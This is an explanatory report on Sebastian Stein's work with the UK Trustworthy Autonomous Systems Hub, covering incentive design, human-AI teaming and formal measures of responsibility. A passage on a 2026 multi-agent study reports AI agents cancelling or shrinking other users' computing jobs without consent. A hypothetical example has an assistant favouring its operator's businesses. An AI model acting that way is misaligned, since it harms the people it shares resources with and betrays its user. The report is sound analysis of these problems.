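# Sebastian Stein's role in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

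## The hub, and what the records say about Stein's part in it

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub ("the hub") was a British research centre that the University of Southampton ran with the University of Nottingham and King's College London from September 2020. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national body that distributes public research money, funded it. Sebastian Stein, a computer scientist at Southampton, co-wrote several of the hub's papers. He studies multi-agent systems, in which several agents (programs, robots or people that choose actions to pursue goals) act at once and may have different goals. It is harder to establish whether he also helped to lead the hub.

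### Aim and organisation

The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) defines an autonomous system as one that takes in information about its surroundings, learns, adapts and makes decisions with little or no human control. This includes driverless cars, drones, robots, automated software and smart devices. At the launch, Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, the Southampton professor who led the hub, gave the examples of a self-driving car on the school run and an app that warns people of a possible virus infection.

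The hub's aim was to make autonomous systems "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". A system is trustworthy if it deserves reliance, and trusted if people do rely on it. It can be one without the other, since patients may refuse a well-tested medical robot and drivers may rely on an autopilot that fails often. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a project page from Nottingham's digital-economy researchers, links trustworthiness both to formal assurance and certification and to the more subjective judgement of users, industry and the public. It cites genetically modified crops and fracking as cases in which public opinion dramatically affected an industry. Engineering alone could not meet this aim, and the Nottingham team included specialists in law, medicine, psychology and sociology as well as computing.

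The idea came out of the Big Ideas initiative at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds engineering and computing. EPSRC managed a national programme made up of the central hub and a set of research nodes. Each node was a university-led project on one aspect of the problem, such as security or resilience. The hub coordinated the nodes and served as what Horizon called the programme's "shop window". It also did its own research, engaged with the public and policymakers, and provided training.

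Much of the hub's research money was meant for researchers outside the hub. Middleton (2021), a set of slides by a Southampton member of the hub's defence and security committee, describes a "pump priming" scheme with up to £5 million for researchers across the UK, in projects of £50,000 to £150,000 each. The hub expected to fund 25 to 80 projects over four years. By March 2021 the whole programme included more than 130 researchers at more than 20 universities.

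Under this arrangement, a person could do hub-funded work without helping to run the hub. For example, Eike Schneiders, a Southampton computer scientist, lists himself in *Selected projects* as a "researcher" on the main hub grant and as principal investigator (the person who leads a grant) on a £14,000 hub-funded study of AI legal advice.

### The money and the missing node

UKRI put £33 million into the programme and, according to the launch announcement, allotted £12 million of it to the hub. Middleton's slides list £11.7 million for the hub and £3 million for each node. Schneiders lists the hub at £14,069,722.

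The gap may come from accounting. UK research councils commonly pay 80% of a project's full economic cost, which includes overheads, and the university covers the rest. UKRI (2021) set that rate for a later group of grants in the same programme. Eighty per cent of £14.07 million is about £11.3 million, which is close to Middleton's figure but doesn't match it. The larger number could therefore be the hub's full cost and the smaller ones the public contribution, though a later addition to the grant would also produce a gap. Both explanations could be checked against UKRI's own record for the grant, number EP/V00784X/1. For the sum announced at the launch, £12 million is the better-supported figure, since both Southampton and the University of Nottingham published it, the latter in *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020).

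*Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, from King's College London, lists the college's share as a partner as £2,167,330, for a project that ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024.

The number of nodes also differs, from seven in early pages to six in later ones. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), a notice to applicants, gives a budget of up to £20.5 million for seven nodes over 42 months. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* lists the seven topics: trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. UKRI announced winners for every topic except responsibility, and gave no reason in that announcement for the omission. The Edinburgh Futures Institute, whose university led the governance node, nonetheless described the programme as having seven nodes.

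In February 2021 UKRI opened a separate competition on responsibility, with £3 million, about the cost of one node, for up to four projects starting in January 2022. Judging by the amounts and the timing, UKRI seems to have split the money for a single large node into several smaller grants. Responsibility is also the subject of the 2022 paper discussed below, which is the easiest place to examine Stein's connection with the hub.

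### Stein's work before and beside the hub

Stein took his doctorate at Southampton in 2008, with a thesis on "flexible service provisioning" in multi-agent systems. The papers he published around that time deal with the practical problem of how a program should hire services from outside providers that vary in quality and may fail. According to his *CV*, he has spent his career since then at Southampton, where he became a research fellow in 2007, a lecturer in 2012 and an associate professor in 2018. He is now a professor there.

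His main subject became incentives. Suppose ten electric cars plug in on one street and the local cable can charge only four of them overnight. If the operator serves whoever reports the most urgent need, every driver gains by exaggerating. Stein applies mechanism design to such cases. This branch of economics and computer science, which he also calls incentive engineering, is the study of rules for allocation and payment under which people who pursue their own interests still produce a good joint result. The University of Southampton's *Dr Sebastian Stein*, an archived staff page, lists papers on electric-vehicle charging from 2011 onwards, including work on the screens through which drivers would bid for electricity. It also lists two 2015 papers on the use of online crowds, one about robots and the other about live video. Stein wrote both with Elliot Salisbury and Ramchurn, the hub's future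 leader, five years before the hub existed.

Stein's largest personal award came in the hub's first months. UKRI named Stein one of 15 Turing AI Acceleration Fellows in November 2020, according to the government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*. The University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI* gives the value as £1.4 million over five years. Stein's CV gives £1.16 million, and the hub's totals differ by a similar proportion. The award was for citizen-centric AI, Stein's name for systems that treat the people affected as active decision-makers with their own preferences. Such systems need information from people, who may misstate their needs to get a better deal, so Stein's earlier work on incentives applied directly. Planned applications included car charging, on-demand transport and disaster response, with partners such as Siemens Mobility,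 Thales and IBM Research.

The fellowship and the hub were separate grants. The university mentioned the hub once in its announcement of the fellowship, near the end, saying that Southampton had recently won the right to host it. The university did not connect Stein with the hub.

### Was Stein a co-investigator?

A co-investigator is a researcher named on a grant as sharing its intellectual leadership with the principal investigator. Neither Southampton's page on the hub nor its profile of Stein gives him that title.

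On the hub's project page, the University of Southampton names Ramchurn as lead researcher and eleven colleagues as "other researchers", including the web scientist Wendy Hall and the geotechnical engineer Susan Gourvenec. Stein is not among them. The same website names him as lead researcher of a different project, so the university's staff lists do include him where he has a leading role. However, the hub's list is only a rough guide to who was on the original award. It does not use the word "co-investigator", and another version of it includes Ann-Marie Hughes, an associate professor, and leaves out Gourvenec, so it is not a fixed record of the people on that award.

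King's College London is more exact, naming Luc Moreau as its principal investigator and ten colleagues as co-investigators. All of them are King's staff, so the list doesn't show what role anyone at Southampton had.

Stein's own accounts are stronger evidence, because he uses the title of co-investigator elsewhere. In his CV he calls himself co-investigator on four grants, the smallest worth £80,000, but he does not mention the hub. He seems to have updated the CV after the hub began, since it includes the Turing fellowship. The word "including" in the heading shows that the grant list is only a selection. However, Stein puts his total as principal or co-investigator at "over £5M", and the listed grants already add up to slightly more than that. If he had been a co-investigator on the £12 million hub, the total would have been far higher, unless he counted only a personal portion of it.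 This is the best evidence that he did not hold the title, though he could have been appointed later.

The other two biographies add less. *Professor Sebastian Stein*, on the Citizen-Centric AI Systems fellowship website, lists him as co-investigator on FEVER, a project on charging stations that need no grid connection, and does not mention the hub. However, the text is in the present tense and the hub's funding ended in August 2024, so a list of current posts could fairly omit it. Stein's University of Southampton staff profile includes "Human-AI Partnerships" among his interests. It describes his research by topic and does not go through his grants, so the hub's absence there means little.

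The title is therefore unconfirmed, and the evidence leans against it. UKRI's grant record could settle the question, and a university web page is not an adequate substitute.

Stein's authorship is much better documented. The University of Southampton lists two of his 2021 papers among the hub's outputs, one with Ramchurn and Nick Jennings, who had supervised his doctorate, and one with Vahid Yazdanpanah, Enrico Gerding and Jennings. Other versions of the page add a 2021 article in a transport-engineering journal and a 2025 conference paper on which Stein is the first of 21 authors. The university's policy unit, Public Policy Southampton, lists another 2021 paper on its page *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub*. That paper, by Yazdanpanah, Gerding and Stein, is about how connected vehicles might coordinate themselves. The work by Stein that Southampton credits to the hub therefore runs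 from the hub's first full year until after its funding ended.

### What a grant acknowledgement proves

The usual evidence of who paid for a piece of research is the acknowledgement, where a paper's authors thank their funders. An entry in a list of outputs does not show this. The acknowledgement in *Reasoning about responsibility in autonomous systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) shows both the use and the limits of such statements. The paper sets out a research agenda for working out who is responsible when people and machines act together. Stein is the third of its seven authors, five from Southampton, one from Utrecht and one from Delft.

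They credit five funding sources. Three are British EPSRC grants for the hub, Stein's Turing fellowship, and AutoTrust, a £1.65 million connected-vehicles project that began in 2018. The other two are the Hybrid Intelligence Center, a ten-year programme of the Dutch education ministry, and Humane AI Net, a European Union project.

The acknowledgement shows that the hub supported the paper. It gives no amounts or percentages for the five grants and doesn't match them to people, so the hub may have paid for most of the work or for a few weeks of one person's time. Stein led one of the five grants and was co-investigator on another, AutoTrust, which is enough to explain his place on the paper. The hub may be listed because of Ramchurn, who led it and is the last author, or because it paid someone's salary. The acknowledgement therefore doesn't show whether Stein was a co-investigator on the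 hub or had any formal post there.

The same caution applies to the outputs that Southampton lists for the hub. The 2021 paper on self-coordinating vehicles concerns the "Internet of Vehicles", a phrase that also appears in AutoTrust's full title, so AutoTrust may well have funded part of the work.

Databases can make the confusion worse. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's catalogue entry for the 2022 paper gives the funding statement in full, with the right number beside each grant. But the table of funders below it lists the numbers of AutoTrust and Stein's Turing fellowship under the hub's name, and the hub's own number under EPSRC. Anyone who relied on the table would count Stein's fellowship as hub money and credit the hub with research that two other grants had paid for.

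## A research agenda for trust between people and AI agents

In July 2021, before the hub was a year old, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings published a paper in the journal *iScience* on how people and AI systems might share work. *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* reviews earlier research and sets out problems that still need solving, but reports no new experiment. The three use "human-AI partnership" to mean people and AI systems that share tasks and decisions, with neither side always in charge.

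The hub helped to pay for the paper. The hub's grant number appears in the acknowledgements alongside the AXA Research Fund and an EPSRC grant on smart cities, while Stein's Turing fellowship is listed separately as personal support. The University of Southampton's *Reach responsible human agent collectives*, a page about another of Ramchurn's projects, also lists the paper as an output, so the hub can't take sole credit. According to a note on authorship, Ramchurn wrote most of the text, including the section on incentives, while Stein wrote two short fictional "user stories" and contributed to the other sections. Stein specialises in incentives, but the note doesn't show which of the ideas about them came from him.

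Under the paper's definition, a partnership is trustworthy by design if its people and machines can rely on each other, if they can organise themselves to use each other's strengths and make up for each other's weaknesses, and if others can hold them accountable for what they do. The paper gives no threshold for any of these conditions, so the definition can guide research but can't serve as a certification test. The conditions can also conflict, because a team that reorganises itself freely is harder to hold to account.

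### Shared bias and shared mistakes

A machine that learns from its user can pick up the user's prejudices and then reinforce them. The paper gives the example of a CCTV operator whose software flags possible intruders. The operator corrects the software based partly on people's age, skin colour or clothes. Because the operator is in charge, the software treats these corrections as true and retrains on them. It then flags more people of the same kind, which strengthens the operator's original belief. A check for bias before installation would miss this, since the bias grows during use.

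Independent reviewers could audit the operators, but Ramchurn and colleagues expect this to be slow and expensive. They also suggest that the software should sometimes resist operators' input. In earlier work they cite, an algorithm detected poorly trained human labellers and gave them new tasks to improve their skills. This approach becomes difficult if most of the input is malicious. The CCTV case is hypothetical, and Ramchurn and colleagues do not estimate how common such loops are or how quickly they grow.

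Mistakes are also hard to trace when people and machines make decisions in turn. In the paper's disaster-response example, drones photograph an area, and people and image-recognition software label the pictures together. Other people choose where to deliver food, planning software helps them assign the deliveries, and a second group of drones flies the routes. If a food package goes missing, the cause could be in any of these steps.

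One remedy is provenance tracking, which keeps a machine-readable record of where each piece of information came from and who acted on it. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016), in *A Disaster Response System Based on Human-Agent Collectives*, built this into a prototype. One entry linked a damaged building or road to the crowd report that first mentioned it and to the drone commander who verified it. But in a large system, such records grow too quickly to analyse in full, and companies may keep part of the data private. Engineers would therefore need to summarise the records without losing the link to the original cause.

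Stein's second story is about this problem. Two relief workers, David and Tom, launch a swarm of 1,000 small drones after an earthquake and lose a third of them in one industrial area. David suspects that Tom sent them into danger. Tom admits asking for scouting support but denies that the loss was his fault. A provenance record could show what each man asked for and what the swarm did next. Dividing the responsibility between them requires further methods, which Stein developed with other colleagues.

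### Dividing the work and checking the team

Designers often give machines repetitive and data-heavy tasks and leave people to set goals and deal with surprises. The 2021 paper argues that simply replacing a person with a machine can increase the workload and waste the machine's abilities. It cites two field studies that predate the hub.

Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, ran an outdoor game with 24 volunteers, in three sessions of eight. Players had 30 minutes to rescue targets from a simulated radioactive cloud, and each rescue needed two players with different roles, such as a medic and a firefighter. In one session a human commander assigned the tasks. In the other two a planning program assigned them, and players could refuse. The team without the program rescued 8 targets, and the teams with it rescued 12 and 11. Players lost health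 when exposed to the cloud, and their average health at the end was 40 without the program and 91 and 72 with it.

The 2021 paper cites this study only for the danger that a team may do badly when its members can choose the tasks they prefer. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues do warn that flexibility could harm performance "if left unchecked". Players refused 11 assignments, all of which would have split an existing team or paired them with someone further away. But the 2021 paper does not mention the main result, that teams with the program did better. That result is weak evidence, since only one team played without the program and each session had different players.

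In the second study, Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues compared two versions of the system in four trials with 40 participants. In version 1 the program sent tasks straight to the players, while in version 2 a commander approved or changed them first. Players accepted 47% (24 of 51) of assignments in version 1 and 77% (30 of 39) in version 2, and the completion rate rose from 42% to 72%.

The human approver may not be the main reason for this. Version 2 also had a clearer map and a new planner that allowed for refusals, and in pilot runs of version 1 the new planner alone cut refusals from eight to none. The commander had also filtered out some assignments before players saw them, which would raise both percentages. According to the 2021 paper, a team with a human mediator also beats a purely human one. The comparison between the two versions included no purely human team, but a separate laboratory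 study of drone operators gave some support to the claim.

Changing roles also make a team hard to verify. Engineers often test software by listing the situations it can meet and checking its response to each. This method fails if the software keeps learning, the people get tired and the roles change during the task. Ramchurn and colleagues propose simulating the whole team many times and having the software explain its likely behaviour, so that a user can ask "what if" questions before relying on it. But a simulation's accuracy depends on how well it models the people. In the 2016 game, for example, the planner's simulations did not allow for players refusing a task.

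### An agent that represents one person

Many of these problems get harder when people want different things. A system that shares out electricity or transport needs to know what each person wants, but people may not want to hand over details of their daily lives. The paper proposes giving each user a personal agent that learns their preferences, keeps them private and deals with other systems on the user's behalf. This is the citizen-centric approach of Stein's fellowship.

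An electric car driver's agent would observe when the driver usually leaves and how much energy the car uses each day. It could then buy electricity when prices suit the driver's routine. If the driver planned a trip beyond the car's range, the agent could book a journey that included public transport and weigh speed and convenience against cost. The agent would run on the driver's own device or with a trusted third party, so no central planner would need the detailed data.

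The agent could learn by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It would ask a question only if the answer was likely to be useful enough to justify bothering the person. A new agent has no history to learn from, so the paper suggests that agents could share data within a family or through a service that makes the data anonymous, although this gives up some of the privacy the agent is meant to protect.

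Stein's other story shows that an agent may also serve the company that runs it. Sarah's assistant, Alice, arranges a meeting with George's assistant, Bob. Alice first lists coffee shops owned by the company that runs it, and Bob, which doesn't know that George dislikes them, accepts the top suggestion. Bob could have asked George to confirm, but people might abandon agents that constantly ask questions. If Bob had learned George's preferences better, it could have avoided the mistake, but Alice would still have listed its company's shops first.

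### Making honesty the best choice

Even a loyal agent can create a problem for everyone else by exaggerating its driver's needs. It might, for example, report a false departure time, as Robu, Stein and colleagues expect drivers themselves to do. The strongest form of incentive engineering makes telling the truth each person's best choice, whatever the others do. Stein, Gerding and colleagues call this "dominant strategy incentive-compatible" in their poster for *A Model-Based Online Mechanism with Pre-Commitment* (2012).

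In a simple example that is not from the 2021 paper, three drivers submit sealed bids for one charging slot. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Anna values the slot at £8, Ben at £5 and Carla at £3. If all three bid honestly, Anna wins, pays £5 and is £3 better off.

No driver can do better by lying. If Anna bids £6 or £20, she still wins and pays £5, but if she bids less than £5, she loses a slot worth £3 more to her than its price. Ben can win only by bidding more than £8, and would then pay £8 for a slot he values at £5. Carla would lose £5 in the same way. A driver's own bid decides whether she wins, but other people's bids set the price, so an honest bid wins exactly when the slot costs less than it is worth to her. This also makes the personal agent's job easier, since it needs only its own driver's preferences.

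Real charging is harder because cars arrive throughout the day, and the operator must make promises before it knows who will come next. In 2012, Stein and colleagues proposed a rule under which the operator commits to charging a car but leaves open when and how fast. They showed that the rule rewards honest reports. In simulations with real-world data, it achieved at least 93% of the benefit possible with full knowledge of future arrivals.

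Pricing that encourages drivers to report truthfully can also make them pay more. Rigas, Gerding and colleagues, including Stein and Ramchurn, compared fixed prices with an auction, based on a more general form of the second-price rule, for assigning cars to charging stations. The auction charged up to 2.2% more vehicles and kept reports truthful, whereas drivers could manipulate the fixed-price system. At busy stations, however, the auction also raised prices, so the stations earned more and drivers were worse off.

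### Where the guarantee fails

These guarantees assume that people act rationally, and Ramchurn and colleagues accept that they often don't. People may settle for the first option that seems good enough, or choose differently when the same options are presented differently. Suppose that Anna doesn't realise that honesty is her best choice. She assumes, as in most bargaining, that she should offer less than the slot is worth to her, and bids £4. Ben now wins and pays £4. The slot goes to someone who values it at £5 instead of £8, and Anna misses out on a gain of £3. The same would happen if Anna's agent had wrongly learned that she valued the slot at £4.

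A second problem arises if the operator learns from past bids. Suppose the same three drivers return the next day, and the operator sets a minimum price £1 below the first day's highest bid. If Anna honestly bids £8, she gains £3 on the first day, but the next day's minimum is £7 and she gains only £1. If she bids £5.50 instead, she still wins on the first day and pays £5. The next day's minimum is then £4.50, so she can bid honestly, pay Ben's £5 and gain another £3. She gains £6 in total by lying on the first day and £4 by bidding honestly on both, even though honesty would be her best strategy if each day's auction stood alone.

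Researchers have made more progress on this second problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Stein, Ochal and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that learns which tasks to accept as they arrive while giving their owners a reason to be honest. In experiments, it typically came within 90% of the best possible total benefit and beat fixed prices by up to 86% in specific cases. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) studies a related case where the planner must also give each participant a set share of the items. But a rule that rewards honesty doesn't help people who fail to see that it does, so it doesn't address Anna's first mistake.

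### A test with personal agents

Personal agents were largely a proposal in 2021, but by 2026 people were handing everyday tasks to AI agents, and researchers could test how those agents interact. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five AI models in each.

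The teams did worse in all four settings, even though their agents could send each other messages. The table gives the results for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents (Opus / Sonnet) | Coordinator (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| A queue for code changes | Share of the best possible value | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
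| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 71% / 65% | 84% / 74% |
| A group meal or trip | One user's specific request met | 44% / 37% | 88% / 75% |

These agents did not have the incentives proposed in the 2021 paper. The experiment had no bids, no prices to ration the shared resource and no rule that rewarded honest reports. In the computing setting, any agent could cancel anyone else's job, and the only deterrent was a log showing which agent had done it. The experiment is therefore evidence against giving everyone a personal agent and leaving the agents to work out how to share resources, but it doesn't test incentive engineering.

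Prices might have prevented some of the failures. Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, and charging for computing time could have freed capacity from low-value jobs without such interference. Other failures had little to do with selfishness. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. An auction would not fix this, because inactive agents would not bid. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the user's request but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

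The comparison also favoured the coordinator on privacy. The coordinator saw every user's request and, in the group orders, everyone's personal notes, including their health conditions. The 2021 paper proposed personal agents partly to avoid giving one system all that information.

Separate agents sometimes did better than the coordinator once Paliskara and colleagues changed the rules. Clinic agents with firmer instructions on urgent bookings succeeded in 95% of cases with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, better than the coordinator with either model. In the group orders, written house rules helped, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator. A stricter rule blocked each order until the agent placing it had read its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with this block, 73% met the user's request, compared with 46% when rerun without it. These results support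 the 2021 paper's broader argument that good individual agents also need well-designed rules between them, although none of the rules that worked here involved a payment.

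## Working out who is responsible in teams of people and machines

In Stein's story about the lost drones, Tom asked for scouting support, so he may have helped cause the loss. But he may not have known the area was dangerous, and protecting the drones may have been David's job. Vahid Yazdanpanah, then a research fellow at Southampton, led several papers on separating these questions of cause, knowledge and duty and making them precise enough for a computer to answer. Stein and Gerding were among the co-authors.

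*Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021), a short conference paper in a track for speculative ideas, lists four open problems and three research directions. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes meanings of the word "responsible". In 2022, Yazdanpanah and colleagues expanded the conference paper into a longer research agenda, whose funding is discussed in the first section. The 2022 paper is a position paper that argues for a line of research and does not test any system.

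### Before and after the event

Responsibility can be forward-looking, about who must do a task, or backward-looking, about who answers for something that has already happened. If Alice agrees to arrange transport for a picnic and Bob agrees to bring the food, each has forward-looking responsibility for their own task.

Forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility can fall differently on the same agents. In *Different Forms*, Yazdanpanah and colleagues imagine two driverless cars reaching a junction at the same time. Neither car alone can guarantee that both will pass safely, because the other may drive forward at the wrong moment. Together they can guarantee it by taking turns, so the pair has forward-looking responsibility for a safe crossing. If they crash, however, each car is individually responsible, because either could have prevented the crash by stopping.

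The 2022 paper ties forward-looking responsibility to reliability. Engineers make a system more reliable when they give each task to an agent that can do it and arrange for another to step in if that agent fails. The paper ties backward-looking responsibility to legality. Even where driverless cars are legal, a court still has to work out after a crash which car, component or person broke a rule.

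Courts could once rely on the principle that whoever acts through another acts himself, which would make the car's owner liable. Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that this principle fits poorly when the owner gives the car no direct instructions and manufacturers, software designers and road operators all had some control. They expect judges to need software that can analyse the cars' logs. They also suggest that formal models could identify the minimum information a car must record. This would help with the problem of records growing too quickly to analyse, which the 2021 *iScience* paper raised.

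### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Backward-looking responsibility itself takes several forms, each with its own conditions.

| Form | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The agent's action helped to bring about the outcome | Red drives forward and hits blue |
| Blame | The agent also knew enough to avoid the outcome | Red could tell how fast blue was coming |
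| Accountability | The agent had a task, could have done it and didn't | A delivery car misses a deadline it could have met |
| Liability | The agent broke a rule that carries a penalty, and could have obeyed it | A car hits a pedestrian when it could have stopped |

The papers are not fully consistent about the first row. The 2022 paper mostly describes responsibility as causing an outcome, while *Different Forms* defines it as having been able to prevent one. These definitions can give different answers. For example, a person who holds a remote brake and watches a crash could have prevented it, but many people would say that only the cars caused it.

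Blame depends on knowledge, but ignorance is not always an excuse. Suppose the red car can't judge the blue car's speed, so it doesn't know whether driving forward is safe. If stopping would be safe in every situation the red car can't rule out, it knew enough to avoid the crash. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use this reasoning to find both cars blameworthy.

### A score for responsibility

These categories say whether an agent is responsible but not how much. For that, the 2022 paper points to a measure from Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper first published in 2004. If an agent's action helped to cause an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

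1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent. An agent whose action was not a cause scores 0.

For example, if a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6. The scores need not add up to 1, since the six supporters in the close election each score 1.

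In this system, an agent's blame is the degree of responsibility it should have expected before acting. Chockler and Halpern give the example of ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner when only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10 if they all thought the live bullets were equally likely to be in any of the rifles.

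Yazdanpanah and colleagues link the measure to resilience through the example of a software system that must update a piece of data. If only one agent can make the update and does so, success depends on that agent, which scores 1. If two agents both act and either would have been enough, success would depend on one of them only if the other had not acted, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

An agent with a score of 1 is therefore a single point of failure. With two agents that are each sufficient, the system can survive losing one; with three, each scores 1/3 and the system can survive losing two. Chockler and Halpern make the same connection and advise engineers to ensure that no component has a high score. The drawback, according to the 2022 paper, is duplicated work.

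The lower scores apply only to success. If neither agent makes the update, either could have prevented the failure by acting, so each scores 1. A backup can therefore make a system sturdier without reducing anyone's responsibility for a failure.

The link to resilience is weaker when the agents can fail for the same reason. Suppose both agents take the new value from the same sensor. Each still scores 1/2 for a correct update, but a fault in the sensor would make both write the wrong value. The formula can show this only if the engineer included the sensor in the model, where it would score 1.

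The formula also does not include how likely each failure is. If each agent fails independently 10% of the time and the sensor never fails, the update fails 1% of the time. If the sensor also fails 5% of the time, the update fails about 6% of the time, but the two agents' scores stay the same.

### The traveller in the desert

A responsibility gap arises when a group is responsible for an outcome but each member's share is unclear. Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate it with an old legal puzzle. One enemy poisons the water in a traveller's canteen, and another then empties it. The traveller dies of thirst. Each enemy can point out that the other's act alone would have killed the traveller, so neither caused the death if a cause has to make a difference to the outcome.

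The formula gives an answer where that simple test fails. In a model where either act is enough to kill the traveller, the death would depend on one enemy if the other had done nothing. So k is 1, and each enemy scores 1/2.

But this model leaves out the order of events. The second enemy emptied the canteen, which stopped the poison from reaching the traveller. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Once the model includes the order, Billy scores 0, because his rock never hit anything. Suzy scores 1 if the model also includes a situation in which Billy throws and misses. If that situation is excluded because Billy never misses, she scores 1/2.

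By the same steps, the poisoner scores 0 and the enemy who emptied the canteen scores 1. That enemy's score falls to 1/2 if the model excludes the possibility that the traveller drinks the poison and survives. The facts are the same in both cases, so whoever builds the model strongly influences the result. The poisoner could also score 0 for the death and still be guilty of attempted murder, which depends on what he intended.

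Even specialists sometimes use the simpler model without comment. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) describes two cars heading for a pedestrian, one of which hits her before the other arrives. It says that the approach gives each car a score of 1/2. If the model included the order of events, the car that never reached her would score 0.

Other theories of causation don't divide the responsibility. *Probabilistic cause and the thirsty traveler* covers a version in which one enemy empties the canteen and the other throws it away. Under its analysis, neither act alone is a cause of the death, but the two together are, so the gap in responsibility remains.

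Responsibility in such cases is harder to work out in mixed teams. If surgeons operate with robots that sometimes act alone and sometimes under close control, a robot's action can be safe when it is taken but make a later failure by the team unavoidable.

### Sharing out a failed task

The clearest formal results come from a workshop paper, *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues, 2021). It deals only with accountability and uses a logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve over time. A team is accountable for a failed task if it received the task and had a way to complete it, and no smaller team within it meets both conditions.

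In the paper's example, a project needs six units of vaccine. Agent 1 can deliver five units, agent 2 three and agent 3 two. The manager gives the job to agents 1 and 2, and also to agents 1 and 3 for safety. If the vaccine doesn't arrive, each team receives half of the accountability and splits it equally between its members. Agent 1 belongs to both teams, so it receives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while agents 2 and 3 receive 1/4 each.

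Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that this division matches the Shapley value, a standard method in economics for splitting a joint result according to each member's contribution. The shares add up to 1, agents in identical positions receive equal shares, and an agent in no accountable team receives nothing. Shapley values usually become very slow to compute as groups grow, but these shares can be computed in time proportional to the size of the input. The paper also proves that a computer can always determine whether a team is accountable, in time proportional to the size of the model.

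That model can be enormous, however, because it must cover every combination of actions. With two options each, six agents produce 64 combinations at every step, and twenty produce more than a million. The method also assumes that agents have perfect information, which real teams rarely have.

A more basic weakness is that an agent's share depends on which teams it belonged to, not on what it did. If agent 1 brought its five units and both partners stayed away, agent 1 would still receive half the accountability. Few people would call that fair, even though the division satisfies the theorem. This way of dividing accountability could also discourage agents from serving in backup teams, since each extra team can add to an agent's share when a task fails.

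### Three proposals

Most punishments are designed for human offenders, and imprisoning a program would have no effect. The conference paper therefore suggests penalties that steer an agent's future behaviour, and it names incentive engineering, Stein's speciality, as one source of methods. This leads to the first proposal in the research agenda, to build agents that take their own responsibility into account when they choose what to do. For example, a driverless car would weigh arriving quickly against the penalty it might incur for causing harm.

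A responsibility score that is reasonable after an accident may make agents less careful beforehand if designers use it to scale penalties. Suppose a fast route is worth 10 points to a car and a slow route 7, and the fast route carries a 5% risk of an accident with a penalty of 100. If the car would bear full responsibility, the expected penalty is 5, so the fast route is worth only 5 and the car takes the slow one. Now suppose the designers multiply the penalty by the 1/(k + 1) score, and a second car's driving would be enough to cause the same accident. The first car's score drops to 1/2 and its expected penalty to 2.5, so the fast route is worth 7.5 and the car takes it. The same calculation can lead the second car to take the risk too.

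Other researchers have since developed the mathematics. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2024) introduced a logic for agents that take responsibility into account when outcomes are uncertain. Mu and Najib (2026) used the Shapley value to divide responsibility and showed how to compute stable sets of strategies, where no agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

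The second proposal concerns conflicts between norms. A car carrying a sick passenger to hospital may have to choose between breaking the speed limit and arriving too late. Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold that an agent is liable for breaking a norm only if it had another option, but here each option breaks a norm. They propose tools that rank norms by importance, with several rankings based on different ethical theories to avoid imposing one view of ethics on every system. But the rankings may favour different choices for the car, and they don't specify in the agenda who would then choose between them.

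The third proposal is to combine logical models with machine learning, because norms change and neither the agent nor whoever judges it has complete information. For example, a car could start with written traffic rules and learn from observation how people in a particular city drive. The agenda names existing methods that researchers might combine to do this, but does not present a working combination.

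### Too many meanings for one number

Critics can object that responsibility is too varied for a single score to measure. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a preprint from the University of York, Porter, Conmy and Morgan (2023) treat it as a mix of ideas that need separating. Chockler and Halpern themselves leave out intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but say a moral judgement would also have to consider what else he could have done.

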